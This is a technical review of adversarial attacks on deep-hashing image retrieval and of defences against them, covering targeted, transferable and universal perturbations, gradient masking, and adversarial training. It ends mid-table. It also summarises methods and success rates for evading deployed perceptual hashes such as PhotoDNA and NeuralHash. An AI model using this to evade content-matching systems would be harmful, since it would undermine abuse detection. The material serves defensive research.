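Random noise of the same size as an adversarial change barely affects retrieval. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval*, using 64-bit codes on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Noise lowered mean average precision (MAP) from 70.11% to 69.85%, while the HAG attack lowered it to 2.34%.

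The attacks also take little computation. HAG originally used 2,000 rounds of gradient calculation, which took about 0.6 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card. Wang and colleagues then limited every attack to 20 PGD steps, which took HAG and PgA about a hundredth of a second. On NUS-WIDE at 32 bits, HAG still lowered MAP to 15.36%, and PgA lowered it to 12.44%. PgA's lead at an equal number of steps suggests that it is stronger because of its choice of code. Its extra emphasis on unflipped bits adds little, lowering MAP at 64 bits only from 12.07% to 11.69%.

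Training the hash codes in other ways did not prevent the attack. PgA lowered MAP on NUS-WIDE from around 80% to between 7% and 15% for six hashing methods built on VGG11. MAP after the attack was lowest for CSQ, which trains every image towards one of a set of codes fixed in advance, and for a variant of CSQ. This is probably because such training makes the clusters tight, so one reference code represents all the relevant images well.

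### Aiming for a chosen class

A targeted attack needs a code to aim for. The simplest choice is the code of one random image from the target class, but that code may lie at the edge of its cluster. Bai and colleagues instead take several images of the target class, nine in most of their experiments, and set each bit to the majority value among their codes. The resulting "anchor code" has the smallest total Hamming distance to those codes, because the majority value in each position leaves the fewest disagreements. In the four-bit example, the anchor code for "husky" would be + + − +. Their attack, DHTA (deep hashing targeted attack), uses PGD to move the query's code towards the anchor code.

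t-MAP measures the attack's success. It is MAP with the target class counted as relevant. On ImageNet, with 64-bit codes and a perturbation limit of about 8/255, the queries scored 1.98% before they were altered. Aiming at the code of a single image raised this to 65.61%, and aiming at the anchor code raised it to 82.10%. Unaltered photographs of the target class scored 70.11%. Images aimed at the anchor code therefore retrieved the class better than real photographs of it did, presumably because the anchor code is in the middle of the class's cluster, while real photographs are scattered around it.

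The attack also worked for target classes that the network had never seen in training, though less well. With ten such classes, t-MAP at 64 bits was 52.17%. The network evidently gives similar codes to images of an unfamiliar class too, so a vote can find their centre.

Moving an input's code towards one class usually moves it away from its original class, so a targeted attack can also work as an untargeted one. On ImageNet, where each image has one label, DHTA lowered ordinary MAP to 1.70%, slightly below HAG's result. On NUS-WIDE, Wang and colleagues found that DHTA lowered MAP only to 26.33%, compared with 14.07% for HAG. Many NUS-WIDE images have several labels, so some images with the target label probably also share a label with the original query.

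### Attackers without the weights

All the results so far assume a white-box attacker. *You See What I Want You to See* (Xiao and Wang, 2021) notes that attacks using only a system's answers typically need several thousand queries per image, and a search service may limit or charge for queries. To use fewer queries, an attacker can make the altered image on their own model. The attack transfers if the image also fools the target system.

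Xiao and Wang studied whether targeted attacks transfer from one network to another. In their first test, they altered images using ResNet152 and tried them on ResNet50. Four standard attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, whereas the same attacks on ordinary classifiers transferred in around 10% of cases.

This is partly because a classifier always outputs some class, whereas most of the space of hash codes is empty. Xiao and Wang's system returns only items within 5 bits of the query, and only about one in 2.2 trillion 64-bit codes is that close to a given code. An image that matches the target's code in the attacker's model is likely to have a code far from any item's in the other model, so the search returns no results.

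Some altered images transfer to other models much more easily than others. Most successful attacks started with a source image and a target image whose codes were only 10 to 20 bits apart in the attacker's own model. Xiao and Wang call these "vulnerable pairs" and define them as starting more than 5 but no more than 18 bits apart. After the attack, the altered images from vulnerable pairs were on average about 16 bits from their targets in the other model, compared with 25 for ordinary pairs. Two networks trained on the same pictures probably place some of the same classes close together, so the image's code starts closer to the target in both. The attacker can find these pairs without access to the target system.

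### Tolerance to noise

An altered image may stop fooling the attacker's model after a slight change, or it may lie in a wide region of similar images that all fool it. Another model has slightly different boundaries, so an image in the middle of a wide region should be more likely to fool that model too.

Xiao and Wang tested the idea by adding random noise to images that already fooled the attacker's model and counting how many still did. With a budget of 16 and noise of size 32, only 24.0% of the images made by plain PGD still worked. The figure was 96.5% for a method that randomly transforms the image at each step and averages the direction of movement over time. The attacks that tolerated noise best generally also transferred best in the first test. This is weak evidence by itself because they compared only a few attacks.

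A better test is to make the altered images tolerate noise and see whether they transfer more often. Xiao and Wang's attack, NAG (noise-induced adversarial generation), searches for an image whose code is close to the target's and whose noisy copies also have codes within 5 bits of the target's on average. They ran it on six networks trained on the same 100 ImageNet classes, with a budget of 32, four times PgA's. They counted an attack as successful if the altered image retrieved at least ten images of the target class.

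| Average success on a different network | PGD | NAG |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable pairs | 11.05% | 16.85% |
| Other pairs | 0.5% | 1.82% |

On the attacker's own network, NAG and plain PGD both usually succeeded more than 90% of the time. Attacks transferred better between similar networks. Those made with NAG on ResNet152 succeeded on 24.5% of vulnerable pairs against ResNet101, but on only 8.4% against DenseNet161, which has a different design. NAG's noise tolerance didn't always improve transfer. From DenseNet161 to ResNet152, plain PGD succeeded 30.0% of the time and NAG 19.4%.

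The results support a link between noise tolerance and transfer, but targeted transfer is still unreliable even with a large budget and hand-picked pairs. Xiao and Wang point out that a wider retrieval radius would raise the success rates.

### One change for every photograph

An untargeted attack should transfer more easily, because it only has to move an image's code out of its cluster, not into a particular one. The HAG paper reported that its altered images could also mislead other models. *Once and for All* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) goes further, with a single pattern of pixel changes that works on any photograph in a collection. The pattern is meant to be added to a person's photographs before they post them, so that a stranger who feeds one into a face-search system cannot find the rest.

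UTAP first combines the codes of 50 photographs of each person by vote, giving one code per person. It combines these codes by a second vote into an overall centre, then searches for a single pattern that moves the codes of all the photographs away from that centre. To keep the search from stalling on photographs whose codes are hard to move, UTAP also moves them away from the centres of randomly chosen subsets of people.

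Tang and colleagues reasoned that a pattern made for one network should work on others because different networks arrange their clusters similarly. Their supporting plots come from networks trained with CSQ, which sets the cluster centres in advance, so some of that similarity may come from the training method.

The next table gives MAP in per cent for CASIA-WebFace, a collection of face photographs, with 64-bit CSQ codes and a budget of 16/255. Each row is a pattern made on one network, and each column is a network it was tested on.

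| Pattern made on | ResNet34 | ResNet50 | VGG16 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 91.1 | 91.1 | 89.5 | 86.3 |
| ResNet34 | 5.0 | 29.6 | 38.6 | 27.3 |
| ResNet50 | 35.7 | 5.4 | 46.7 | 26.3 |
| VGG16 | 46.7 | 58.2 | 6.5 | 17.0 |
| VGG19 | 31.6 | 28.0 | 22.4 | 5.1 |

The pattern reduces search accuracy nearly to chance on the network it was made for, where chance is about 4% with 28 people in the collection. It also makes the search much worse on other networks, though they still find many photographs of the right person.

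The pattern also transferred between training methods, which is a stronger test of the shared-centre idea. A pattern made on a ResNet50 trained with CSQ lowered MAP from 64.8% to 21.3% on a ResNet50 trained with HashNet, which does not fix its centres in advance. A pattern made on the HashNet model lowered MAP on the CSQ model from 91.1% to 12.2%.

Someone using the method to protect their own photographs would need to know who is in the database and have some photographs of each person, which is a demanding requirement. Tang and colleagues used only 28 people per collection, each with more than 500 photographs, while a real face-search system may include millions of people. A vote among that many people's codes might be close to a tie on most bits, so moving away from the resulting centre might achieve less.

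### Attacks that use image generators

The newest attacks use a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step, instead of changing the pixels directly. *HUANG* (Huang and Shen, 2025) adds noise to the attacker's photograph and then uses the model to remove it. At each step, the attack adjusts the picture to bring its code closer to that of a target image, and removes part of the picture's difference from the original so that the two still look alike.

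HUANG reached a t-MAP of 63.49% on NUS-WIDE against 32-bit codes from DPSH, an established hashing method, compared with 51.28% for the targeted version of Yuan and colleagues' attack. Unaltered queries scored 46.39%, since images with several labels often match a target label by chance. HUANG also altered the images more than DHTA did, with the typical change to a pixel value nearly twice as large on FLICKR-25K.

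Huang and Shen describe the attack as black-box, but its nudges use gradients from a hashing model, and they name no substitute model to supply those gradients. They measure transfer between code lengths of DPSH. On FLICKR-25K, images made for one length scored between 68% and 70% on another, compared with 71% to 78% on their own. This result is useful because an attacker may not know the code length, but it provides little evidence about whether the attack would work on an unfamiliar network.

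*DiffHash* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need class labels to choose a target. A language model writes a short description of the target image, and a small trained network turns the description into a code. DiffHash then adjusts the photograph's latent representation, the compressed form the diffusion model works on, until the decoded picture's code is close to that code. Against 32-bit CSQ codes from a ResNet-50, it scored a t-MAP of 79.97% on NUS-WIDE, compared with 75.77% for the best earlier attack and 58.61% for HUANG. The margins were smaller on FLICKR-25K, and at 16 bits an older method beat it on two of the three collections.

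These rankings are somewhat uncertain because the same older attack scores very differently from paper to paper. The following t-MAP figures are all for DHTA on NUS-WIDE with 64-bit codes and a budget of about 8/255.

| Tested by | Hashing model | Unaltered queries | DHTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | VGG-11 | 38.7% | 88.8% |
| Huang and Shen | DPSH | 47.6% | 48.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | CSQ, ResNet-50 | 25.5% | 43.3% |

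DHTA gains 50 points in its own paper and about one point in Huang and Shen's. Different hashing models may explain some of this gap, but an attack with full access to the weights should gain much more than one point. The newer papers may have run DHTA without that access or with weaker settings. The gap is larger than most of the improvements they claim. The published algorithms for HUANG and DiffHash also have no step that clips the finished image to the 8/255 limit, which makes the comparison with PGD attacks harder to judge.

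### What the benchmarks leave out

These experiments rank or select images by hash code alone, without the re-ranking stage that many deployed systems add. Such systems may also compress or resize a submitted photograph before passing it to the network. Huang and Shen found that JPEG compression noticeably weakened the older attacks but had only a small effect on their own.

Class labels are a crude measure of harm. If the labels distinguish between breeds, an attack that makes a husky query return malamutes counts as a complete success, although a user might hardly notice. This matters most for transfer attacks, because vulnerable pairs are images that are already fairly similar under the attacker's model.

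The models are also a narrow sample. AlexNet, VGG and ResNet are all more than ten years old, and each had a hashing layer trained on labelled classes. None of these experiments tested attacks on codes made by taking the signs of a general-purpose embedding, as in Hugging Face's text search. The clusters there may be looser, and one reference code may represent the relevant items less well. An attacker altering text also has to replace words or characters, rather than make tiny changes to pixels.

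The transfer experiments also favour the attacker. Xiao and Wang's six networks were all trained on the same 100 ImageNet classes, and Tang and colleagues' networks were all trained on the same 28 people. An attacker facing a commercial service would probably have to train a substitute on different pictures with different labels, so the success rates could well be lower.

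## Does hard quantisation make the attack harder?

Attackers who alter pixels work with the network's continuous outputs, although the search uses only their signs. Rounding the outputs to signs could protect a system because it hides the gradient that an attacker follows and absorbs some small changes. But it also enlarges others, so its overall effect is not obvious.

### What rounding does to one output

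At position 7 of the husky query in the first section, the network's output is 0.2. Suppose a stored item has +1 in that position. The position contributes the product of the two values to the similarity score. The table shows how far the score falls when an attacker lowers the output.

| Output lowered by | New output | New bit | Fall in score, full precision | Fall in score, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
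| 0.10 | 0.10 | +1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.19 | 0.01 | +1 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 0.21 | −0.01 | −1 | 0.21 | 2 |
| 0.60 | −0.40 | −1 | 0.60 | 2 |

Lowering the output by 0.19 leaves the code unchanged. This is real robustness, because an attacker cannot alter a bit without pushing the output across its boundary. Lowering the output by 0.21 crosses the boundary by only 0.01, but this flips the bit, and the score falls nearly ten times as far as it would at full precision.

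Rounding also makes the boundary harder for an attacker to find, but doesn't move it. The sign function is flat at every output in the table, so its slope is zero there and gives no indication of how close the boundary is or which direction leads to it.

Hard quantisation absorbs some changes and magnifies others. These effects cancel out on average when the changes are independent of the quantisation boundaries, but an attacker who knows the boundaries can aim for changes that will be magnified.

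The earlier 1,024-bit example gives a rough estimate of how much rounding helps the attacker. There, a change of length 0.35, aimed at the smallest margins, was enough to lower the true neighbour's score to the level of the best of a million unrelated items. If the system ranked by full-precision cosine instead, the neighbour would start at 0.8 and the best unrelated item would score about 0.15. An attacker who doesn't know the neighbour would then need a change of length 0.98, which almost replaces the embedding. An attacker who does know the neighbour would need a change of length about 0.13 with rounding and 0.70 without.

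Under those Gaussian assumptions, rounding makes the attack several times easier for someone who can change the embedding directly. The rounding step's lack of a gradient matters more for an attacker who can only change pixels, because they have to work through the network.

### Replacing the flat slope

Hashing networks use tanh in place of the sign function during training, and an attacker can do the same. The slope of the stand-in function is called a surrogate gradient. For tanh, it is 1 − tanh²(z), where z is the network's output for one bit before tanh is applied.

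| z | Slope of sign(z) | Slope of tanh(z) | Slope of tanh(0.1z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.00018 | 0.079 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.000000008 | 0.042 |

At z = 5, tanh is saturated, meaning it is so close to +1 that it hardly changes any more. Its slope is over 4,000 times smaller than at z = 0.5. At z = 10, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds tanh(z) to exactly 1, and the computed slope is zero.

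Rescaling the input to tanh restores the slope. At z = 5, tanh(0.1z) is over 400 times as steep as tanh(z), and the code stays the same because 0.1z and z have the same sign. Yuan and colleagues' attack therefore uses tanh(αz), with α between 0 and 1, and starts with a small α. The same method works on networks trained with the increasingly sharp curve tanh(βx) that Luo and colleagues describe. A large β flattens the curve almost everywhere, but an attacker can replace it with a small one.

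PGD uses only the sign of the slope for each pixel, so if the attack had just one bit to flip, a tiny slope would do no harm unless it was exactly zero. With several bits, one with a larger slope can outweigh one with a smaller slope. Suppose one bit still has to flip and has z = 3, where the slope is about 0.01, while another has already flipped and has z = −1.2, where the slope is about 0.30. If changing a pixel helps one bit and hurts the other equally, the larger slope of the flipped bit determines the direction of the change, and the attack keeps pushing a bit that no longer needs to move.

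Following HAG, Wang and colleagues ignore a bit once its tanh output is past 0.8 on the desired side. In the example, tanh(−1.2) is −0.83, so the attack ignores the flipped bit and the other one sets the direction. Ignoring such bits improved their attack only slightly, so saturation was evidently a minor obstacle on the models they tested.

### Why a failed attack may prove nothing

A code is robust if no perturbation within the budget changes it much. An attack that stalls because the gradient is zero may have missed a perturbation that would change the code substantially. Researchers call this gradient masking. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways a defence can cause it: steps with no usable gradient, randomness, and long chains of computation in which the gradient vanishes or explodes.

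Defences that round the input are a well-known example. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. An attacker cannot run ordinary gradient descent through these discrete steps. On CIFAR-10, the encoding alone appeared to keep a classifier's accuracy at 50% under attacks of up to about 8/255.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) got round the encoding with backward-pass approximation. The attacker runs the network forwards with the real encoding, then calculates the slopes backwards using a smooth approximation. Under this attack, the encoding gave no measurable improvement over an ordinary network. Combined with adversarial training, it did worse than adversarial training alone. A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), adds that the attack may be much weaker if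 the forward run doesn't use the true function. For a hash code, this means checking progress on the real bits and using tanh only for the slopes.

Binarised neural networks, which round their internal weights to ±1, also seemed to resist attack better than ordinary networks. They are only an analogy for hash codes, where the rounding comes at the end, but researchers have studied them more thoroughly. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) suggested that gradient masking might explain their apparent resistance.

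Gupta and Ajanthan (2020) confirmed this in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* by multiplying a network's final outputs by a single positive number, which restores the slopes but cannot change any prediction. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Network | Plain PGD | PGD with rescaled outputs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 0.00 | 0.00 |
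| ResNet-18, binary weights | 26.98 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, full precision | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 47.32 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 78.01 | 0.01 |

Three checks gave warning signs before the rescaling. Giving PGD more steps did not make it more effective. The binary network was fooled more often by images made to fool a full-precision version than by images made with its own gradients. An attack that uses no gradients left the binary-weight ResNet-18 with an accuracy of 0.41%, compared with 0.55% for the full-precision one. Each of these checks would also work on a hashing model.

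Gupta and Ajanthan also compared adversarially trained networks. Under the rescaled attack, which made the gradients usable, the full-precision network kept about 47% accuracy and the binary-weight networks kept between 39% and 42%, so binary weights were a slight disadvantage.

### Training outputs towards ±1

Quantisation loss widens the bit margins at the output, but an image's resistance to attack depends on its distance to the boundary in pixel space. This distance is roughly the output margin divided by how fast the output changes as the pixels change.

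Suppose that z is 0.2 and falls by 0.05 for each unit of pixel change, so the boundary is 4 units away. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 raises z to 2 and the rate to 0.5, so the boundary is still 4 units away. But tanh(z) rises from 0.20 to 0.96, which shrinks its gap from +1 from 0.80 to 0.04, so the quantisation loss almost disappears.

Real training does more than rescale the last layer, and may well move some boundaries away from the training images. But the quantisation loss does not favour networks that respond less sharply to their input. The steep response also makes training harder, because saturated outputs leave almost no gradient to learn from. *Rescuing Deep Hashing from Dead Bits Problem* (2021) attributes bits that stop learning to this combination of saturated functions and quantisation loss.

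Li, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) provide the most direct evidence on robustness in *ARIA*, a study of image attribution, the task of matching an altered photograph to its original in a trusted database. They trained networks on attacked examples, with and without a penalty on the gap between each output and its sign. In an exact search for the originals of edited photographs, the network without the penalty ranked the right image first 96.1% of the time, and 93.4% under an 8/255 attack. With the penalty, the figures were 92.1% and 85.2%.

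The penalty therefore lowered accuracy before any attack, and the attack then lowered it by another 6.9 points, compared with 2.7 without the penalty. A second pair of networks, trained against stronger attacks, showed the same pattern, with losses of 4.4 and 2.3 points. With so few networks the evidence is limited, but it doesn't support the idea that wider output margins protect against changes to the input.

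### Product quantisation

Product quantisation, like sign codes, includes a step with no usable gradient. It cuts an embedding into blocks and replaces each block with the nearest entry, or codeword, in a short list. With eight blocks and 256 codewords per list, the stored code is eight 8-bit numbers, or 64 bits. A block's codeword stays the same until the block moves closer to another codeword, and then the code jumps.

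Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Deep Product Quantization Network for Image Retrieval*, replaced the hard choice with a soft one. If z is one block of the query's embedding and cₖ is the k-th codeword, the soft choice gives that codeword the probability

pₖ = exp(z·cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(z·cⱼ),

which changes smoothly with z. For three codewords with similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 to the block, the probabilities are 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20. The real system would pick the first codeword.

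An attacker can lower the probability of that codeword, but the block may then switch to the next most probable one. Codewords that are both close to the block are usually close to each other, so the search results may hardly change. Feng and colleagues therefore also tried pushing the block away from all the codewords in proportion to their original probabilities. Their baseline attack pushed the full-precision features away from their original values without using the codewords. The table gives MAP in per cent for 16-bit codes, with both the query and the database quantised and a budget of 8/255.

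| | CIFAR-10, AlexNet | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | NUS-WIDE, AlexNet | NUS-WIDE, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered queries | 81.0 | 83.6 | 65.7 | 72.1 |
| Away from the original features | 27.5 | 19.9 | 47.7 | 37.0 |
| Away from the chosen codewords | 13.7 | 16.0 | 31.5 | 30.9 |
| Away from all likely codewords | 12.3 | 13.6 | 28.9 | 28.5 |

The hard choice of codeword did not stop the attack, and knowing the codewords helped the attacker. Part of that advantage may be speed, since each attack ran for only five PGD steps and the baseline starts slowly. The baseline uses the distance between the image's current and original features, which has zero gradient before the image is changed.

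Feng and colleagues also tested a variant that quantises only the database and leaves the query at full precision. (Their formulas define it this way, although one sentence in the paper swaps the two.) In all twelve combinations of network, dataset and code length, MAP under their strongest attack was 0.3 to 2.2 points higher when the query was quantised too. This may be because quantisation removes changes that cross no boundary, but the gain is tiny compared with the damage from the attack.

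Most of the damage seems to happen in the features, before any rounding. Images altered to fool a VGG16 system with 24-bit codes lowered MAP to 13.8% on the 16-bit version, almost the same result as images made for the 16-bit version. Training the network and its codewords together raised accuracy on unaltered queries but made the attack more damaging. With AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and the longest codes, MAP under attack was 6.5% after joint training, compared with 17.2% when the codewords were added afterwards.

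### Perceptual hashes under realistic limits

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in a study of deployed systems, *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. Perceptual hashes are short codes that platforms use to recognise known images after minor edits. The study tested three: Microsoft's PhotoDNA (1,152 bits), Meta's PDQ (256 bits) and Apple's NeuralHash (96 bits).

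They considered only black-box attackers, who could see the hashes but not the system's workings. They used 100 photographs, allowed at most 5,000 queries for each, and limited visible distortion to 0.1 (a per-pixel L2 measure). An untargeted attack succeeded if at least 30% of the bits changed. A targeted attack succeeded if the resulting hash differed from a chosen hash in at most 10% of the bits.

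| | Highest untargeted success | Highest targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 1% | 0% |
| NeuralHash | 28% | 0% |
| PhotoDNA | 92% | 0% |

Madden and colleagues conclude that the three systems are notably robust under these limits, and that earlier studies found them weaker because those studies allowed more queries or more distortion. This seems fair for targeted attacks and for PDQ, but it is hard to call PhotoDNA robust when attacks on it succeeded 92% of the time. All three systems output rounded codes, so rounding alone cannot explain results that range from 1% to 92%.

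Madden and colleagues argue that part of the resistance comes from random variation in the hashes. The same picture always gets the same hash, but slightly different pictures get hashes that differ irregularly. A black-box attacker has to estimate gradients from these differences, but very small changes to the picture often leave the hash unchanged, and larger ones give estimates that are mostly noise. As a defence, they propose inverting a tenth of the bits at random, which lowered the highest attack success rate from 92% to 27% for PhotoDNA and from 28% to 2% for NeuralHash.

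This is gradient masking again, but here it offers some practical protection if the service limits queries and keeps its model secret. An attacker with the model's weights doesn't have to estimate gradients from hashes, so the result can't be used to judge white-box robustness.

### The test that would settle it

The cleanest test would attack one trained network twice, using the same pixel budgets. One attack would try to disrupt the ranking by full-precision embeddings, and the other would try to disrupt the ranking by their signs, each with an objective suited to its ranking. If the sign ranking degraded more at small budgets, the changes that quantisation magnifies would outweigh those it absorbs.

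The budgets would have to start well below 8/255, because at 8/255 an undefended network may already rank no better than chance, with or without rounding. The test would also need attacks that don't use gradients, to reveal gradient masking. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) has some of these features. It tests a way of strengthening eight existing perceptual hashes, using white-box and black-box attacks adapted to the defence, at three budgets. It also measures how often unrelated images match, because a system that matched almost everything would look robust.

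Rounding reorders many items even without an attack, so each ranking should be compared with the same system's ranking before the attack. *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?* (2026) measured this reordering on four collections with no attacker. Sign codes, which store one bit per number, reversed the order of two items in 35.9% of comparisons. Among the fifth of comparisons that were closest at full precision, they reversed 47.1%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Storing four bits per number reduced the overall rate to 2.1%.

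No published study appears to have run this test on sign codes. The closest is by Li and colleagues, who searched for the originals of edited photographs among two million others. They used both an exact search over full-precision embeddings and an index that sorts the embeddings into 1,024 clusters and compresses them by product quantisation. The table gives the percentage of searches that ranked the right image first, with an attack budget of 8/255.

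| Network | Exact search | Exact search, attacked | Compressed index | Compressed index, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.4 | 0.9 | 88.6 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet classifier trained on attacked examples | 97.4 | 79.7 | 86.3 | 31.2 |
| ARIA, trained on attacked examples | 96.1 | 93.4 | 91.6 | 85.1 |

With ordinary training, the attack defeats both searches, so we can't learn anything by comparing them. The other two networks lose far more with the compressed index than in exact search. The ImageNet classifier loses 18 points in exact search and 55 with the index, while ARIA loses 3 and 7. The classifier's embeddings have 2,048 numbers and ARIA's have 256, so the index compresses the classifier's much more heavily, which may explain its larger loss.

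Some of the loss may come from the clusters, since the index usually searches only a few of them and an altered query can end up in the wrong one. However, the attack only pushed the full-precision features away from their original values, and an attacker who also used the codewords could probably have done more damage to the index. Sign codes may do even worse, since in the comparisons without an attacker they reversed the order of two items 35.9% of the time, compared with 22.4% for a 64-bit product quantiser.

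## Can training on attacked examples keep the codes stable?

A hashing network normally trains only on ordinary photographs, so its training doesn't penalize it for giving a slightly altered photograph of a husky a very different code. Adversarial training attacks the training photographs and teaches the network to give the altered versions suitable codes. This makes the codes considerably more stable, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered queries, and the strongest attacks still badly degrade the search results.

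### An attack inside the training loop

Adversarial training consists of two nested problems. If θ stands for the network's weights and L for a loss that is high when an altered image x′ has an unsuitable code, the aim is to find

min over θ of the average, over all training images x, of [max over permitted x′ of L(x′; θ)].

The inner problem is to find the worst change to each image within the perturbation budget. The outer problem is to find weights that keep the loss low even then. Neither has an exact solution for a real network, so training alternates between approximate ones. Wang, Lin and Li (2022), in *CgAT*, use these steps:

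1. Choose a reference code for each photograph in a small batch.
2. Hold the network fixed and run seven steps of PGD on each photograph, moving its code away from the reference code. No pixel value may change by more than 8/255.
3. Hold the altered photographs fixed and adjust the weights so that their codes move back towards the reference codes.
4. Recompute the batch's codes with the new weights, then go on to the next batch.

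The weights in step 3 follow the loss

L = L_ori − λ(b\*·f(x′))/K,

where L_ori is the ordinary hashing loss, b\* is the reference code and λ sets the weight of the defence. When the outputs are all ±1, the identity from the first section turns (b\*·f(x′))/K into 1 − 2D/K. If an attack has moved a 64-bit code 16 bits from its reference, this equals 0.5, and training tries to bring it back to 1.

Raising λ made the network more robust on NUS-WIDE but less accurate on unaltered queries. At λ = 2, both scores fell.

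### Which code should an altered image have?

Because a hashing network has no output for a class such as "husky", the defender, like the attacker, has to choose a reference code.

ATRDH, the first adversarial training method for deep hashing, dates from 2021. According to Wang, Lin and Li, it alters each training image to move its code towards a randomly chosen class, then pulls the altered image's code back towards the original's. CgAT (2022) and SAAT (Yuan and colleagues, 2023) instead use a code that represents the image's class relations. They calculate this code with essentially the same formula as the pharos code.

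The earlier four-bit example shows why this could matter. The husky query's own code was + + + +, and its pharos code was + − − +.

| Distance to | Husky A | Husky B | Husky C | Teapot A | Teapot B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The query's own code | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| The pharos code | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Even if training succeeds completely and the altered husky gets its original code back, Teapot B still ranks above Husky B because that code was poor. If the altered husky gets the pharos code instead, all three huskies rank above both teapots.

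The reference code also affects the attack in step 2. A randomly chosen target class may be easy or hard to reach, so ATRDH may often train on attacks much weaker than the strongest available. CgAT and SAAT train on stronger attacks and also train toward a different code, so their advantage over ATRDH can't be credited to the choice of code alone.

### What the defences achieve

Wang and colleagues tested ATRDH when they introduced PgA. The table gives MAP in per cent for 16-bit codes on FLICKR-25K, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

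| Queries | No defence | After ATRDH |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 80.39 | 72.75 |
| HAG | 24.75 | 41.99 |
| SDHA | 20.50 | 37.65 |
| PgA | 15.70 | 31.52 |

ATRDH doubles MAP under the PgA attack but lowers it by 7.6 points on unaltered queries. PgA still cuts the defended model's MAP by more than half.

CgAT does better on both counts. The next table gives its results for 32-bit codes made with DPSH, using AlexNet for FLICKR-25K and VGG11 for the other two collections.

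| Collection | Queries | No defence | ATRDH | CgAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLICKR-25K | Unaltered | 84.00 | 76.65 | 77.12 |
| | SDHA | 19.34 | 39.18 | 53.42 |
| | CgAT's own attack | 17.04 | 27.96 | 37.89 |
| NUS-WIDE | Unaltered | 82.20 | 70.38 | 72.05 |
| | SDHA | 17.82 | 46.14 | 64.22 |
| | CgAT's own attack | 9.93 | 30.83 | 54.36 |
| MS-COCO | Unaltered | 60.50 | 48.04 | 54.13 |
| | SDHA | 10.07 | 29.47 | 40.37 |
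| | CgAT's own attack | 8.87 | 22.57 | 34.15 |

Wang, Lin and Li report that CgAT's MAP exceeds ATRDH's by an average of 18.61 percentage points on FLICKR-25K, 12.35 on NUS-WIDE and 11.56 on MS-COCO. These averages are over 16-, 32- and 64-bit codes and apply only to the SDHA attack.

The FLICKR-25K figure probably overstates the improvement because it includes a gain of 30.77 points at 64 bits, where CgAT scored 69.91% under SDHA. HAG, usually the weaker attack on this collection, lowered the same model to 50.85%, only 6.87 points above ATRDH's result, so SDHA evidently missed more damaging changes. Without the 64-bit result, the average gain under SDHA is 12.5 points.

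SAAT also beats ATRDH under attack, but not always on unaltered queries. The next table shows MAP averaged over codes of 16, 32, 48 and 64 bits, all made with AlexNet. Yuan and colleagues designed the attack used here, which was the strongest of the untargeted attacks they tried.

| | Unaltered: no defence | ATRDH | SAAT | Attacked: no defence | ATRDH | SAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLICKR-25K | 82 | 72 | 73 | 15 | 33 | 40 |
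| NUS-WIDE | 78 | 66 | 61 | 12 | 39 | 50 |
| MS-COCO | 57 | 51 | 50 | 11 | 23 | 32 |

SAAT did not lead in every test. With 16-bit codes on FLICKR-25K, it scored 38.05% under HAG and 35.26% under SDHA, both almost four points below ATRDH. It also gave little protection there against targeted attacks. Yuan and colleagues' own targeted attack reached a t-MAP of 79.65% on the SAAT-trained model, compared with 88.62% on the undefended one.

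### The cost in clean accuracy

CgAT and SAAT both make search less accurate for ordinary users, even when no one attacks the system. CgAT lowered MAP on unaltered queries by 4.9 to 13.6 points, depending on the collection and code length, and SAAT lowered it by about 17 points on NUS-WIDE.

Comparing defences only by their scores under attack can therefore mislead, because a defence may score higher by losing more accuracy on unaltered queries. Wang and colleagues also trained a model on PgA's attacks, with the pharos code as the reference, which is almost the same method as CgAT. On NUS-WIDE at 32 bits, this model scored 68.50% on unaltered queries and 37.70% under PgA, compared with 65.90% and 42.22% for ATRDH. At 64 bits the order reversed, with 62.34% and 49.70% for the PgA-trained model and 68.69% and 39.54% for ATRDH. At both lengths, the model that was more accurate on unaltered queries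 was less robust. This trade-off is not fixed, since CgAT beat ATRDH on both measures in every comparison on DPSH codes.

The same defence can also fall at very different points on this trade-off. With CSQ codes and a VGG11 network on NUS-WIDE, Wang and colleagues' version of ATRDH scored 75.52% on unaltered queries but only 18.34% under HAG, while Yuan and colleagues' version scored 57.62% and 35.60%. A new defence's lead over ATRDH therefore depends partly on how its developers trained ATRDH.

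### A fast method that failed

Running seven attack steps for every update makes training several times slower. Free adversarial training avoids this by using each gradient calculation twice, once to update the network and once to improve the attack. It repeats each batch m times so that the attack can build up over several steps. Xiao and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 with CSQ codes and a ResNet50, and reported the results in the appendix to their detection paper. The table gives MAP in per cent, with an attack budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

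| Training | Unaltered | 8-step attack | 40-step attack | 100-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
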